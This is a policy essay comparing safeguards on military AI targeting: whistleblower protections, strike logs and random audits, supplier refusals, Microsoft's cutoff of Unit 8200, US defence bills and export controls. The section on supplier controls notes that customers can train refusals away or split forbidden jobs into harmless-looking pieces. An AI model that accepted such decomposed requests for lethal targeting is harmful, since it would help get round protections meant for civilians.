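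Schiff's bill would protect staff who report concerns about military AI. This is a weaker safeguard because a report may come after the strike. The bill also lets the defence secretary decide which protections are appropriate. One clause withdraws confidentiality in cases of "significant misconduct, including violations of law", but it is unclear whether this applies only to people who have broken the law or also to someone who reports another person's crime.

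An approver with doubts may need a lawyer's support against a commander. Hegseth's Pentagon has fired the military's top lawyers, who advise leaders on the law of war, according to The Intercept (2026). Their successors have reason to be careful about objecting.

### Logs and outside audit

Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. An army without good records of when it used a program cannot find out how often the program was wrong.

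Schiff's bill would require records of the data behind each target, the system's logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would also create a central record of system failures and near misses.

Outside auditors could check a random sample of strikes instead of every one. Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli strikes in Iran over 40 days. If auditors chose 300 at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the overall error rate was below 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They would have to find out independently who or what each strike in the sample hit, since an army's own records may repeat the original error.

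Just Security notes that most of the bills focus on technical failures and few require anyone to report civilian harm. Reports of technical failures might not include the Minab strike, because the missiles hit the intended coordinates and Maven had no known malfunction. The Pentagon office that would oversee testing under the Senate draft also faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, Liang reports.

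Auditors depend on the armed forces for access, as the inspector general's experience shows. In May 2026 the same office announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects and strikes targets. American forces under that command have killed more than 200 civilians in the Caribbean and the Pacific on suspicion of drug trafficking. The evaluation may lead to better procedures, but too late for those already killed. In a genocide, auditors working for the government would probably lose their jobs or their access, although any surviving logs could later help convict the perpetrators.

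### Controls that suppliers build in

A company that runs its model only on its own servers can check requests as they arrive, block some of them and suspend a customer. Classified work makes this harder, because only staff with security clearances may see the requests. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon combines cloud access with cleared employees. A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. A copy that the supplier can no longer monitor will still refuse them, although a customer with full access to the model may be able to train the refusals away.

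AI models often have too little information to identify the requests they should refuse. Suppose an analyst asks a model to rank 500 phone numbers by how often each contacted a particular number. The request could look the same whether the analyst is trying to find a kidnapped child, arrest demonstrators or choose homes to bomb. A customer can also split a forbidden job into pieces that look harmless. Stricter refusal training would block more harmful requests, but also many legitimate ones.

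The customer can also change supplier. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore in a court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven, the system that had run Claude. According to Just Security, that work helped American forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in Iran. A supplier that insists on refusals also takes a legal risk, because the D.C. Circuit has accepted refusals as grounds for excluding Anthropic.

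Suppliers have an easier task when the customer shares their aim. Palantir's tool for rechecking targets needs no secret monitoring, because commanders presumably do not want to bomb schools by mistake. But commanders who want to kill civilians can switch off such a tool, or use it to confirm that they have found the people they intend to kill.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped the army prepare air strikes. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

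Microsoft's own monitoring had not revealed this. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. It investigated again only after journalists published details from leaked documents and insiders. Its investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, without reading the customer's data, and found support for parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

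The withdrawal came late. The surveillance system had been running since 2022, and the Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, apparently intending to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including for cybersecurity. Its decision probably delayed the unit and cost it some money. The decision also showed other customers that a supplier might enforce its terms, but there is no public evidence that it prevented a strike.

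If only one supplier withdraws, its competitors can take the business. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) therefore calls on all technology companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain. A boycott that broad would be much harder to evade. But it would remove tools that can reduce mistakes, and armies could still use models they had already downloaded.

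### Bills and export controls

A legislature can bind the defence department and all its suppliers at once. The Senate committee's draft, approved on 10 June 2026, would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. They would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and understand the situation it operates in. The draft also prohibits AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and it drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill that would allow autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement. But it endorses autonomous weapons in general, and Liang reports that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

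The bills differ on whether they cover software that finds targets. Schiff's bill exempts systems whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets, along with systems that are not weapons, so much of its framework might not apply to software like Lavender. The House version of the defence bill is vaguer about safeguards but covers more software. It would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The Senate draft also covers military AI used in targeting.

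Neither chamber's bill would limit the pace or scale of AI-assisted attacks. Negotiators from the two chambers normally agree on a final text that passes in December or January, but the Senate's failed vote in July made the outcome less certain. Even a strong law could fail in secret if the executive classified its violations of the law or interpreted the exceptions broadly. Legislators are also unlikely to forbid an atrocity that most of them support.

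Export controls let one government restrict what another can buy. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the American government used existing rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone. Officials can therefore cut off an advanced model quickly when they see a threat to national security. But military AI seems to have no equivalent of the policy on conventional arms exports, under which officials weigh the risk that a buyer will misuse the weapons.

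Export controls can be used against repression. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Hikvision, because of abuses in Xinjiang. The restrictions made it harder for the companies to buy American components, but they continued to operate. Controls on models are also limited because nobody can recall a model once people abroad have downloaded it. Governments may also make exceptions for their allies, and a country's export controls don't restrain its own army.

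### How the safeguards compare

The table gives rough judgements of what each safeguard can do when it works well. A strike may be a mistake, kill bystanders whose deaths commanders permitted, or be meant to kill civilians.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Mistaken harm | Permitted harm | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Commanders | Large reduction | Small reduction, through fewer strikes | None |
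| Lower permitted civilian harm | Commanders | Fewer deaths per mistake | Large reduction | None |
| Recent, independent second source and time to use it | Commanders | Large reduction | Small reduction | None, and may make the killing more accurate |
| Right to refuse | Commanders and military courts | Some reduction | Some reduction | Little, unless many refuse |
| Logs and outside audit | Armed forces and auditors | Fewer repeated mistakes | Some pressure if published | Evidence for later trials |
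| Cloud controls and trained refusals | Suppliers | Little | Some reduction | Delay, until the customer switches |
| Withdrawal of service | Suppliers | Little | Some reduction | Delay, or more if rivals also refuse |
| Legislation | Legislators and courts | Depends on the rules | Large reduction if it limits the harm allowed | Little if legislators share the aim |
| Export controls | The supplier's government | Little | Some reduction | Some reduction, if imposed early |

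Commanders can do the most to prevent mistakes and permitted harm. When commanders intend the harm, the remaining safeguards depend mainly on refusal within the chain of command and on people outside it. Governments object most strongly to giving outsiders this power.

### The case against outside limits

Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic" for insisting on limits, Lyngaas reports, but there is a serious military argument against such limits. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to American special operations forces, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must make decisions. The side that decides faster has an advantage, so a rule that delays one army may get its soldiers killed. A company that imposes such a rule does not answer to those soldiers or to voters, and it may know nothing about the secret intelligence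 behind an order.

The argument about speed applies to some safeguards much more than others. Commanders choose thresholds and limits on civilian harm before an attack, software can keep logs without delaying anyone, and auditors do their work afterwards. Checking a second source takes time, but the House bill exempts missile defence, and Schiff's exempts some defences against incoming fire. Gary Corn, the former adviser to the Joint Chiefs, described the Pentagon's approach as "sprint as fast as we can with scissors" and thinks it puts too much emphasis on speed.

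Some proposed rules would put the military at a disadvantage. Under Schiff's bill, an armed drone that lost contact with its operator could not choose a new target by itself. An enemy could then protect its forces by jamming the signal.

The complaint about accountability is also much weaker against laws and official audits, which come from elected legislators and public institutions. It has more force against a company that might disable a system during a battle. Suppliers could reduce that danger by publishing their limits before they sign a contract and, unless they have strong evidence of atrocities, by giving notice before they withdraw.

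When governments say they are accountable, they mean that they answer to their own voters, but most of the people at risk from their strikes live abroad. The parents in Minab cannot vote in American elections, and Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli ones.
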